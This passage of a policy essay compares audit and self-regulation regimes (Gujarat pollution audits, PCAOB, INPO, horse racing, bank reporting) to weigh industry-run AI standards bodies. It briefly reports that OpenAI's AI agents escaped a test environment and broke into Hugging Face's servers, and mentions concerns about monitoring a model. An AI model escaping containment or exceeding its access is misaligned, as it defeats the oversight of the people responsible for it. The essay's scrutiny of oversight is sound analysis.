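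| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, fees of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Late in the second year, they also took measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

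Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time, but it rarely did either to plants only slightly over.

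Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new system. The parts also depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect a guaranteed fee and invent the readings. If back-checks were the only change, an honest auditor could still lose customers to a lenient one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that changing who pays would be enough.

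### Bond ratings

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor. Credit ratings have a similar problem. A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Investors rely on the rating, but the company chooses the agency and can take its business elsewhere.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. This doesn't prove that the fees corrupted the ratings, because many investors with their own money at risk also misjudged mortgages. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues summarize, comes closer to isolating the effect of payment by comparing ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by bond issuers and the other by investors.

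The agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which is hard to explain by differences in method alone. The study did not assign payment at random, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but it focuses on who pays, which the experiment could not separate from its other changes.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which issuers had to pay credit rating agencies upfront. This gave an agency less reason to fear losing its fee over a poor rating, but issuers still chose their agencies, so it still had reason to worry about the next contract.

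### Company auditors after Enron

American companies also hire the accountants who check their books. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts.

The large accounting firms used to inspect one another through peer review. Deloitte's favorable review of Andersen came out within weeks of Enron's collapse. In 2002 Congress replaced peer review for auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the SEC. The PCAOB decides who may audit these companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. The SEC appoints its board, and most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so an accounting firm can neither choose its inspector nor withhold the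 inspector's pay.

But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The American reform therefore has something like Gujarat's back-checks, without its random assignment or central fund.

Some evidence suggests that inspection still helps. Several countries long refused to let PCAOB inspectors examine local accounting firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux's 2016 paper, *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Access to inspection was not assigned at random,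 so other differences between countries may explain part of the gap.

Audits still have many faults. In 2024 PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An opinion may also be right even when the auditor gathered too little evidence for it.

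Independence from accounting firms hasn't protected the PCAOB from politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. In June 2026 its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to overhaul its inspections, according to Cohn's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026). The board also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would make the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports.

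In August the board was preparing to close its office representing investors, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). But in November it created five specialist enforcement units, which Prickett's *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (2026) describes as a way to strengthen its investigations. It is too early to tell whether these changes will make audits better or worse.

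### AI testers need permission

An outside tester can depend on an AI company without taking its money. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. A tester who embarrasses a company may not get access to its next model, and the agreement may limit what the tester can publish about the current one.

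GAO avoided this problem by testing chatbots covertly, but it could see only what a customer sees. An inspector of a company's policing would need to see the accounts the company flagged, the bans it imposed and the cases it decided not to report to the police, and only the company can supply those records.

The Gujarat method could work for some inspections of AI companies. An outside body could assign inspectors to the companies, pay them from a common fund and have a second team recheck a fifth of their decisions. For example, both teams might review the same random sample of banned accounts without seeing each other's conclusions.

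The method would need some changes for AI companies. Two honest investigators may disagree about whether a conversation was fraud or fiction, which is harder to settle than comparing two chemists' readings from the same pipe. A bonus for matching the second team could then reward inspectors for guessing what others will think. There are also only a few leading AI companies, and an inspector may need months to understand one company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning a client's books takes a lot of work, and these would suit AI companies better than a new inspector each year.

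### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI has shown how sensitive contact with an outside inspector can be. In July 2026 the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. An inspector of customer misuse would depend on the same kind of cooperation, although this incident did not involve such misuse.

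On October 1, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also METR's technical contact.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

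In a joint letter, the dismissed employees denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to a news outlet concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that the company might use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors less access.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

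OpenAI hasn't published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, and an employee who works with an auditor can still break the rules. But OpenAI chose METR, employed METR's technical contact and judged whether that contact had shared too much. Staff who saw the dismissals may become more cautious with outside inspectors even if OpenAI's account is true.

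A written agreement on what an inspector may see and what staff may hand over would reduce this risk. If an independent person settled disputes about the agreement, an employee accused of oversharing could appeal to them.

### Separating the rules from the tests

Nguyen and colleagues published their proposal on July 23, 2026, while the White House was considering an AI standards body modeled on FINRA. They compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that pay for their own ratings. FINRA addresses such conflicts by giving public members a majority on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues doubt this is enough, because public members can develop conflicts of their own. They would instead split the work into three parts, with separate organizations and funding for each.

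| Part | What it involves | Who would pay for it or do it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | Defining what "safe" and "tested" mean | Funders with no money from AI companies |
| Infrastructure | Building shared testing tools | AI companies would pay, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering body |
| Evaluations | Testing the models | Public-interest institutions, such as the research organization RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights group |

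For misuse, a specification might set the largest acceptable share of wrongful bans. The infrastructure would include software to draw a random sample of bans, and the evaluators would decide how many of those were wrong. A company that paid for the software would have no say over that limit.

The evidence from Gujarat and the ratings agencies supports keeping companies from choosing their evaluators or controlling the evaluators' pay. The proposal is less clear about who would pay the evaluators. It calls for multiyear financial commitments from AI companies, tied to guaranteed access to their models, including unreleased ones. Industry money need not be a problem if a company cannot withdraw it after a bad result, as the PCAOB's compulsory fee shows. But a company that disliked its evaluator could decline to renew a voluntary commitment when it expired.

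The proposal also lacks back-checks, which may have accounted for much of the improvement in Gujarat. Shared tools would make it easier for a second team to repeat an evaluation, but someone would have to pay that team and act on what it found.

Letting companies pay for the tools is also risky. A tool that scores one chatbot response at a time would miss a scam like the dating apps, even if the evaluator using it were fully independent. The people who write the specifications should therefore be able to reject a tool or order changes to it.

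### Does only industry have the money and skill?

AI companies and their defenders could object that nobody else can afford this work or knows how to do it. Funding is the easier problem to solve. Charging one company 0.1% of $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million, about as much as the budget of the US government's AI testing center. In Gujarat the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. That ratio may not carry over to AI, but it shows that independent inspection can cost much less than the harm it prevents.

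Expertise is harder to buy. Nguyen and colleagues agree that it has become concentrated in private companies and accept that industry could fund and staff most of what is missing. They suggest that companies lend engineers to build the shared tools, while public funders train evaluators through scholarships and offer them stable careers. Conflict-of-interest rules would discourage evaluators from using the job as a route to a better-paid one at an AI company. But training enough people would take years, and companies could still outbid public institutions for the best evaluators.

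The shortage of qualified evaluators may be less serious for misuse than for other AI risks. An evaluator needs rare technical knowledge to judge whether a new model could help carry out an advanced cyberattack. Deciding whether a company wrongly banned a novelist or ignored an obvious romance scam is more a job for experienced fraud investigators, whom banks and police forces already train.

Even skilled, independent inspectors need someone to act on their findings. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat had reason to clean up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. Nguyen and colleagues do not say what should happen to an AI company that fails an evaluation.

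## Which combinations of private policing and public power have worked?

Gujarat's regulator was strict with the dirtiest plants and mostly left the others alone. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should instead respond to how a company reacts when told to do better, cooperating if the company does and getting tougher if it resists.

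### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator's options can be pictured as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the wide base, where inspectors advise and persuade. The next levels are warning letters, fines, and criminal charges, and at the tip the company loses its license. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* explains that an inspector using the pyramid starts at the bottom, moves up if the company shows no willingness to comply, and comes back down once it does.

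Intermediate penalties make the threat of the most severe one believable. Suppose that obeying a rule costs a company $1 million a year and losing its license would cost $20 million. A regulator that can only revoke licenses will hardly ever do so for an ordinary breach. If the chance is one in 100, the company's expected loss is $200,000, so it does better by breaking the rule. But a company that has already ignored a warning and a fine might face a one in ten chance of losing its license, which raises the expected loss to $2 million. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that showing companies this capacity to escalate encourages them to cooperate at the lowest level of enforcement.

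Escalating enforcement fails if the regulator can't tell who is complying, or if everyone knows it will never use its harshest penalty. A government that could only send an AI company a letter or shut down a service with hundreds of millions of users would lack the intermediate penalties this method needs.

Braithwaite's *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) proposed a form of self-policing that belongs near the base of the regulatory pyramid. Each company writes rules to suit its own business, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. The company then runs its own inspection group, whose head must tell the regulator whenever management overrules the group. Breaking the approved rules is against the law. Government inspectors spend most of their time checking the company's inspectors.

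The duty to report an overruling could have mattered at OpenAI, where leaders reportedly overruled some employees who wanted to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Under Braithwaite's scheme, a regulator would have learned of that decision in 2025, months before the attack.

Companies could write rules they already meet, and a regulator who knows less about the business might not notice. The regulator would also need staff to review a separate rulebook for every company, which would be impractical for thousands of small firms but looks manageable for a handful of leading AI companies.

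Braithwaite cites several studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues of research on corporate crime. The review found the clearest effects where authorities combined several measures. That fits the pyramid but doesn't test it, since an authority can combine advice, inspections and fines in any order. Better evidence comes from industries that tried self-policing with different amounts of public power behind it.

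### A chemical industry promise without penalties

The American chemical industry began policing itself with almost no enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by the end of the decade most Americans viewed the industry unfavorably. Its trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

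*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. It tracked 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that one pound of the worst counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. About 130 companies were members of the program in 1990, and they owned roughly a third of the plants.

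Members started out dirtier than similar companies and then improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis, which mainly compared companies before and after they joined or left, but few companies did either, so this analysis had little data. Neither analysis found that membership helped. Some of the gap could come from members reporting their emissions more carefully than other companies.

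King and Lenox suspect that membership worked partly as a "smoke screen". A dirty company could point to the program when critics complained, and outsiders had trouble telling that company apart from members that were trying to improve.

The industry's total emissions, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could have made the program look like a success by truthfully reporting its members' progress. Its successor, the American Chemistry Council, now publishes such figures. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 but does not report how non-members did. AI companies' counts of banned accounts also lack a comparison group.

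The industry resisted the criticism at first, then took it seriously. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the association changed the program's leadership, brought in outside verification and set up a way to discipline members. He believes the changes helped, and cites later research in which members were more likely to have management systems that cut their toxic waste.

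Studies of the outside verification, which became compulsory in 2005, are less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other companies at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Part of the reason may be that members hire their own certifiers, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. A certifier can also confirm that a company has a good procedure for reducing waste even if the company hasn't reduced any.

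Before certification began, the program may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce emissions. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. That would fit the companies' incentives, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while steady emissions mostly harm the neighbors.

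### Promises under surveillance

The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. These companies also promise to keep policing themselves, but the agency can't be sure they will. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined which companies kept that promise, using data on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

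Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to follow through on promises to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. They conclude that self-policing is useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

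The findings on surveillance and threats are compatible, because a company can know that inspectors visit often without having been threatened with punishment if it doesn't confess. A company that makes a promise under threat may do just enough to make the threat go away. Another possible explanation is that the threatened group contained more companies that were never going to improve, since regulators threaten companies they already suspect and the study could not assign threats or inspections at random.

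Past offenders, the companies that most need to change, were the least likely to keep their word. This is a reason to doubt that asking a careless AI company to police itself better would reform it.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors saw that one more accident could put them all out of business, and they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO, is named for that shared danger and judges the arrangement a surprising success.

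INPO's inspection teams include employees of other power companies, who know where a plant like their own is likely to cut corners. They judge it against standards that go beyond the law, list what needs fixing and give it an overall score. According to INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a poor result can have several consequences:

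- The industry's mutual insurer receives the reports, and the results affect what a company pays for cover.
- Other chief executives learn which plants are falling behind. They also sit on INPO's board.
- If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive goes to the company's chief executive and then to its board of directors. INPO can suspend its membership as a last resort.
- If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO makes sure that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds out.

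The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own inspectors and can close a plant. King and Lenox write that the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO therefore handles the milder stages of enforcement, while the government holds the most severe sanctions.

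American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980. INPO now reports that the median plant is available to produce more than 93% of its maximum, and that workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near record lows. Unplanned shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO and the industry took steps to reduce them.

Several other things could have produced the long improvement. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Operators gained experience, and some of the weakest plants closed. Many states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, so an idle reactor cost its owner more. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked that change, along with mergers among the owners, to a 10% rise in operating performance. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but no one can say how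 much. Every American operator has belonged to it throughout, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals.

Secrecy makes this harder. INPO keeps its reports confidential because plant staff speak more freely if their words won't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The public therefore has to rely on INPO's summaries, which can be difficult to reconcile. INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events", which can be forerunners of something worse. In its chapter, dated January 2025, it calls this "challenging". A year later, one of its executives, Jeff Place, said the industry had beaten its target every year (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). Both statements could be true, but outsiders would need the data to know.

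INPO and the NRC can also miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had continued for years while both bodies inspected the plant.

Other industries have wanted to copy INPO. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies police themselves "as an important supplement to government oversight", according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The commission thought chief executives could press their peers to do better, as they do at INPO.

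The conditions that helped INPO are hard to reproduce, though. It has only 22 member companies, and for most of its history they barely competed with each other, so they could share their mistakes freely. The start-ups now designing new reactors do compete, and Place told Gallier that INPO was negotiating nondisclosure agreements with some of them to protect their inventions. There are also few AI companies, but they compete much more like these start-ups than like the old utilities.

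They also lack the utilities' shared fear. A meltdown anywhere could close every reactor in the country. No romance scam will close every chatbot.

### Horse racing's private rule-writer

In horse racing, Congress gave a private body public powers from the start. Each state used to set its own rules on drugs and track safety, so a trainer banned in one state could sometimes race in another. In 2020, after a run of horse deaths at Santa Anita in California and a federal doping case, Congress created a national system under the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA).

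The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA) is a private nonprofit that drafts rules, which take effect only if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves them. Five of its nine directors must come from outside the industry. It can investigate, fine and suspend people, who can appeal penalties to a judge at the FTC, then to the commissioners and finally to a court. Its safety rules took effect in July 2022 and its anti-doping program in May 2023.

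Deaths are easier to count than fraud, and the Jockey Club, which registers Thoroughbreds, has tracked them since 2009. That year, two horses died for every 1,000 race starts. By 2021, before HISA's rules applied, the rate had dropped to 1.39. Tracks under HISA recorded 1.23 in 2023 and 0.90 in 2024. Over the same period, the rate rose from 1.63 to 1.76 at the few Thoroughbred tracks outside the system, mostly in states that had resisted it.

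HISA can't take credit for all of the improvement. The death rate fell by about 3% a year between 2009 and 2021, and at that pace it would have reached roughly 1.27 by 2024 anyway, though the actual rate at HISA's tracks was well below that. The other tracks aren't a perfect comparison, since they may already have had older horses, worse surfaces or less money. These rates also leave out horses that die in training. Even so, the gap between HISA's tracks and the others widened after HISA's rules took effect, which is stronger evidence than there is for INPO.

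HISA has faced constitutional challenges for as long as it has existed. In November 2022 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that Congress had given a private body too much power, because the FTC could reject HISA's rules but not rewrite them. Congress fixed this within weeks by letting the FTC change the rules. Two other appeals courts then upheld the law. In July 2024 the New Orleans court accepted the new rule-making process but objected that HISA could investigate and punish people before the FTC had any say. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the court to reconsider the case in light of a newer decision about telephone subsidies.

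FINRA has faced a similar challenge over expelling firms before a public agency reviews the decision. The more power a private body has over members who are required to join, the more closely a public agency has to supervise it. That would count against letting an AI industry body make the final decision on punishment, however good its investigators were.

### Banks that report their customers

Unlike these industries, banks have to monitor millions of strangers. Their duty to report suspicious activity is the closest existing match for how AI companies monitor accounts.

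Software at an American bank flags odd patterns, such as a run of cash deposits just under the amount the bank must report. An employee reviews each alert. If the bank suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more, it generally has 30 days to send a report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN stores the reports in a database that police and prosecutors can search. The bank must not tell the customer, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report.

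Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. OpenAI refers about two cases a day to the police.

The usefulness of the reports is disputed. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them about their activity in 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, investigators followed up on 4% of reports, for example with a subpoena. If that rate held for all 19, the banks reviewed more than 600 alerts for each follow-up.

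The banks want lighter duties, and their figure understates how much the police use the reports, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency have said that in more than 80% of the cases they recommended for prosecution, the main suspect appeared in a related filing by a bank or similar firm. That figure overstates how much the reports are used, because it includes routine reports of large cash transactions and counts filings that may have contributed nothing to the case.

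Banks' incentives lead them to overreport. If, for example, a report costs a bank $300 to prepare, and failing to file an important one could bring a $10 million penalty, the bank saves money by filing whenever the chance of that penalty is above 0.003%. It pays nothing extra if the report is useless. The economist Előd Takáts compared the result to crying wolf, because each report becomes less informative to the police as the number of reports grows. Amazon's million reports of abuse images with no usable leads put the same kind of burden on NCMEC.

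Banks that fail to monitor transactions can face large penalties, though these can come late. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offenses and agreed to pay about $3 billion. For more than six years its software had failed to monitor 92% of the value of its customers' transactions, and criminal networks had moved hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts. Investigators found the gap because they had the power to examine the bank's systems. No authority routinely examines an AI company's misuse team in this way.

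Much of the harm from a bank's caution falls on its customers. A bank that has filed several reports on someone may close the account to avoid further trouble, and secrecy rules can stop it from explaining why. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in the 2021–22 financial year, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to figures from the financial regulator. Some of those customers were criminals, and others were small charities, immigrants who send money home, or shopkeepers who handle a lot of cash, but nobody publishes how many closures were mistakes.

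An AI company under a similar duty would probably do as banks do and report and ban more people, and it would have a legal reason not to tell them why. It would also know less about them than a bank does, because a bank has to check a new customer's identity and an AI company often has only an email address. A duty to report is therefore safer if somebody also checks a sample of the reports and bans for mistakes. Bank rules do much less about such mistakes than about missed reports.

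### The cases against the conditions

The table compares these cases with the five conditions from the economic models. The entries are rough judgments, and the cases also differ in ways the table doesn't show, such as how hard the underlying problem was.

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Self-policing promises to the EPA | INPO | HISA | Bank reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see violations | Partly, through emissions data | Yes, where inspectors visit often | The NRC can; the public mostly can't | Yes, deaths are counted | Examiners can; the public can't |
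| The company bears enough of the loss | For accidents more than pollution | Mainly through fines | Yes, through shutdowns and insurance | Partly; owners lose the horse | Mainly through fines |
| Exclusion hurts | Little, and nobody was expelled | No membership to lose | Yes | Yes, a suspension stops a career | Yes, for innocent customers too |
| The public threat is credible | Not for breaking the codes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the courts allow it | Yes, but often late |
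| Judges don't gain from the verdict | No, companies graded themselves | No, companies audit themselves | Partly; rivals inspect, but members pay | Mostly, with appeals to the FTC | No, the bank judges its own customers |
| Result | No faster improvement in emissions | Better compliance under close surveillance | Large improvement with several possible causes | Fewer deaths, on early evidence | Many leads, many useless reports, unknown harm to the innocent |

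## Would an industry-run standards body for AI reduce misuse?

By late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a self-regulatory organization modeled on FINRA. It would mostly set standards for testing new models before release. Much AI misuse appears only in user accounts, after a model has passed those tests. The organization would do little about that misuse unless it also checked how companies police their users.

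### From an executive order to a private plan

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2. It required agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). A clause quoted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, rules out mandatory licensing.

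The US government soon became stricter. Anthropic temporarily disabled two of its models in June after the government imposed export controls on them, and OpenAI changed one of its own at officials' request before releasing it. Both companies called these demands excessive, so they had a reason to want a standing body with predictable rules.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-run standards body for AI on July 14. Days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Officials had not decided how to fund it, what it would test or what the SEC would do.

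The government-backed plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), attributes the stall to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations could be true. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it went further.

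The companies that met officials at the White House on August 4 accepted the voluntary review scheme, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know which models the scheme covered or who the trusted partners were.

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December they had not announced a launch.

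Five days after that report, the White House published its own agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls on their models, independent audits and a board committee to review progress, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Nobody announced a way to enforce these promises.

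| Plan (2026) | Government's role | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Reviews models that companies choose to submit | Companies have accepted an unpublished scheme |
| Hassabis's standards body | Oversees it, and could make its tests compulsory | Proposal |
| Treasury-backed regulator | Supervises it through the SEC | Stalled |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | None | Planned |
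| Joint Commitment | Published it, with no stated means of enforcement | Signed by six companies |

Britain has also chosen to cooperate with AI companies rather than compel them. In October, its AI Security Institute offered expertise to an industry-wide standards effort and said it did not want to impose requirements (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). On December 4, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had signed ten principles for responsible development. A British foundation had drafted the principles after a meeting with King Charles.

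### How Hassabis's body would work

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes a process with roughly five steps:

1. The standards body picks a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and sets thresholds on them. A model that reaches the thresholds is "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. The lab voluntarily shares each such model up to 30 days before release.
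3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. The body updates its tests, perhaps every quarter. Labs help to write the early ones, but it later develops secret tests of its own, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
5. Once the process has proved reliable, the government makes it compulsory, and a frontier model has to pass before its developer can offer it in the United States.

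The industry would probably provide most of the money, because testers need expensive computers and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis does not say that outsiders would hold a majority, as they must at FINRA.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from its first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares his plan with Hassabis's and with that of Sam Altman, who wants an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three men want outsiders to test the most powerful models before public release, but they disagree about who should have the final say.

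Amodei's proposed agency would have a credible threat of enforcement from the start, while Hassabis's body would have to rely on goodwill until the government acted. But Congress has not passed a law creating such an agency. A private body could start work sooner, which may be why Anthropic is helping to build one even though Amodei, its chief executive, would prefer an agency.

The aviation model has another advantage for controlling misuse. The FAA approves aircraft designs, but it also inspects airlines for as long as they fly and can ground them. An AI agency with both jobs would keep checking companies after their models went on sale.

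Zuckerberg's position is less clear. He reportedly helped stop the government-backed regulator, then signed the Joint Commitment and called it "a start". These actions are consistent if he objects mainly to an outside body having power over Meta.

### Testing models and policing users

Testing before release can find problems that any user could produce on demand, but not those that depend on who the user is or that show up only across thousands of conversations. The known cases include both kinds.

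| Case | Could a test before release have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Grok's sexualized images | Yes, a tester could have asked for one |
| The attack plans that GAO obtained | Probably, if the testers were as persistent as GAO's |
| The fake dating profiles | No, each conversation looked like ordinary role-play |
| The Tumbler Ridge shooting | Partly; testers might have found that ChatGPT explained how to evade its safeguards, but not that staff would decide against calling the police |
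| The fake accounts that copied Claude | No, the problem was who opened the accounts and how many there were |

Testing would therefore help with some serious misuse, provided that somebody could delay a model that failed. xAI already knew what Grok's "spicy" setting was for, so testing would not have been enough without someone to stop the company.

Hassabis devotes one sentence to the period after release, proposing that labs work with the standards body to fix "critical post-release vulnerabilities". But a romance scammer who uses a model as its developer built it is not exploiting a vulnerability. Hassabis also recommends watermarks, which could help people recognize a fake image, but the person pictured would still have been humiliated.

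The Joint Commitment is mostly about how models behave, and one of its aims is to keep them from breaking into computer systems on their own. Trump left misuse by people to public enforcement, telling reporters, "I believe we are going to nab them", and naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

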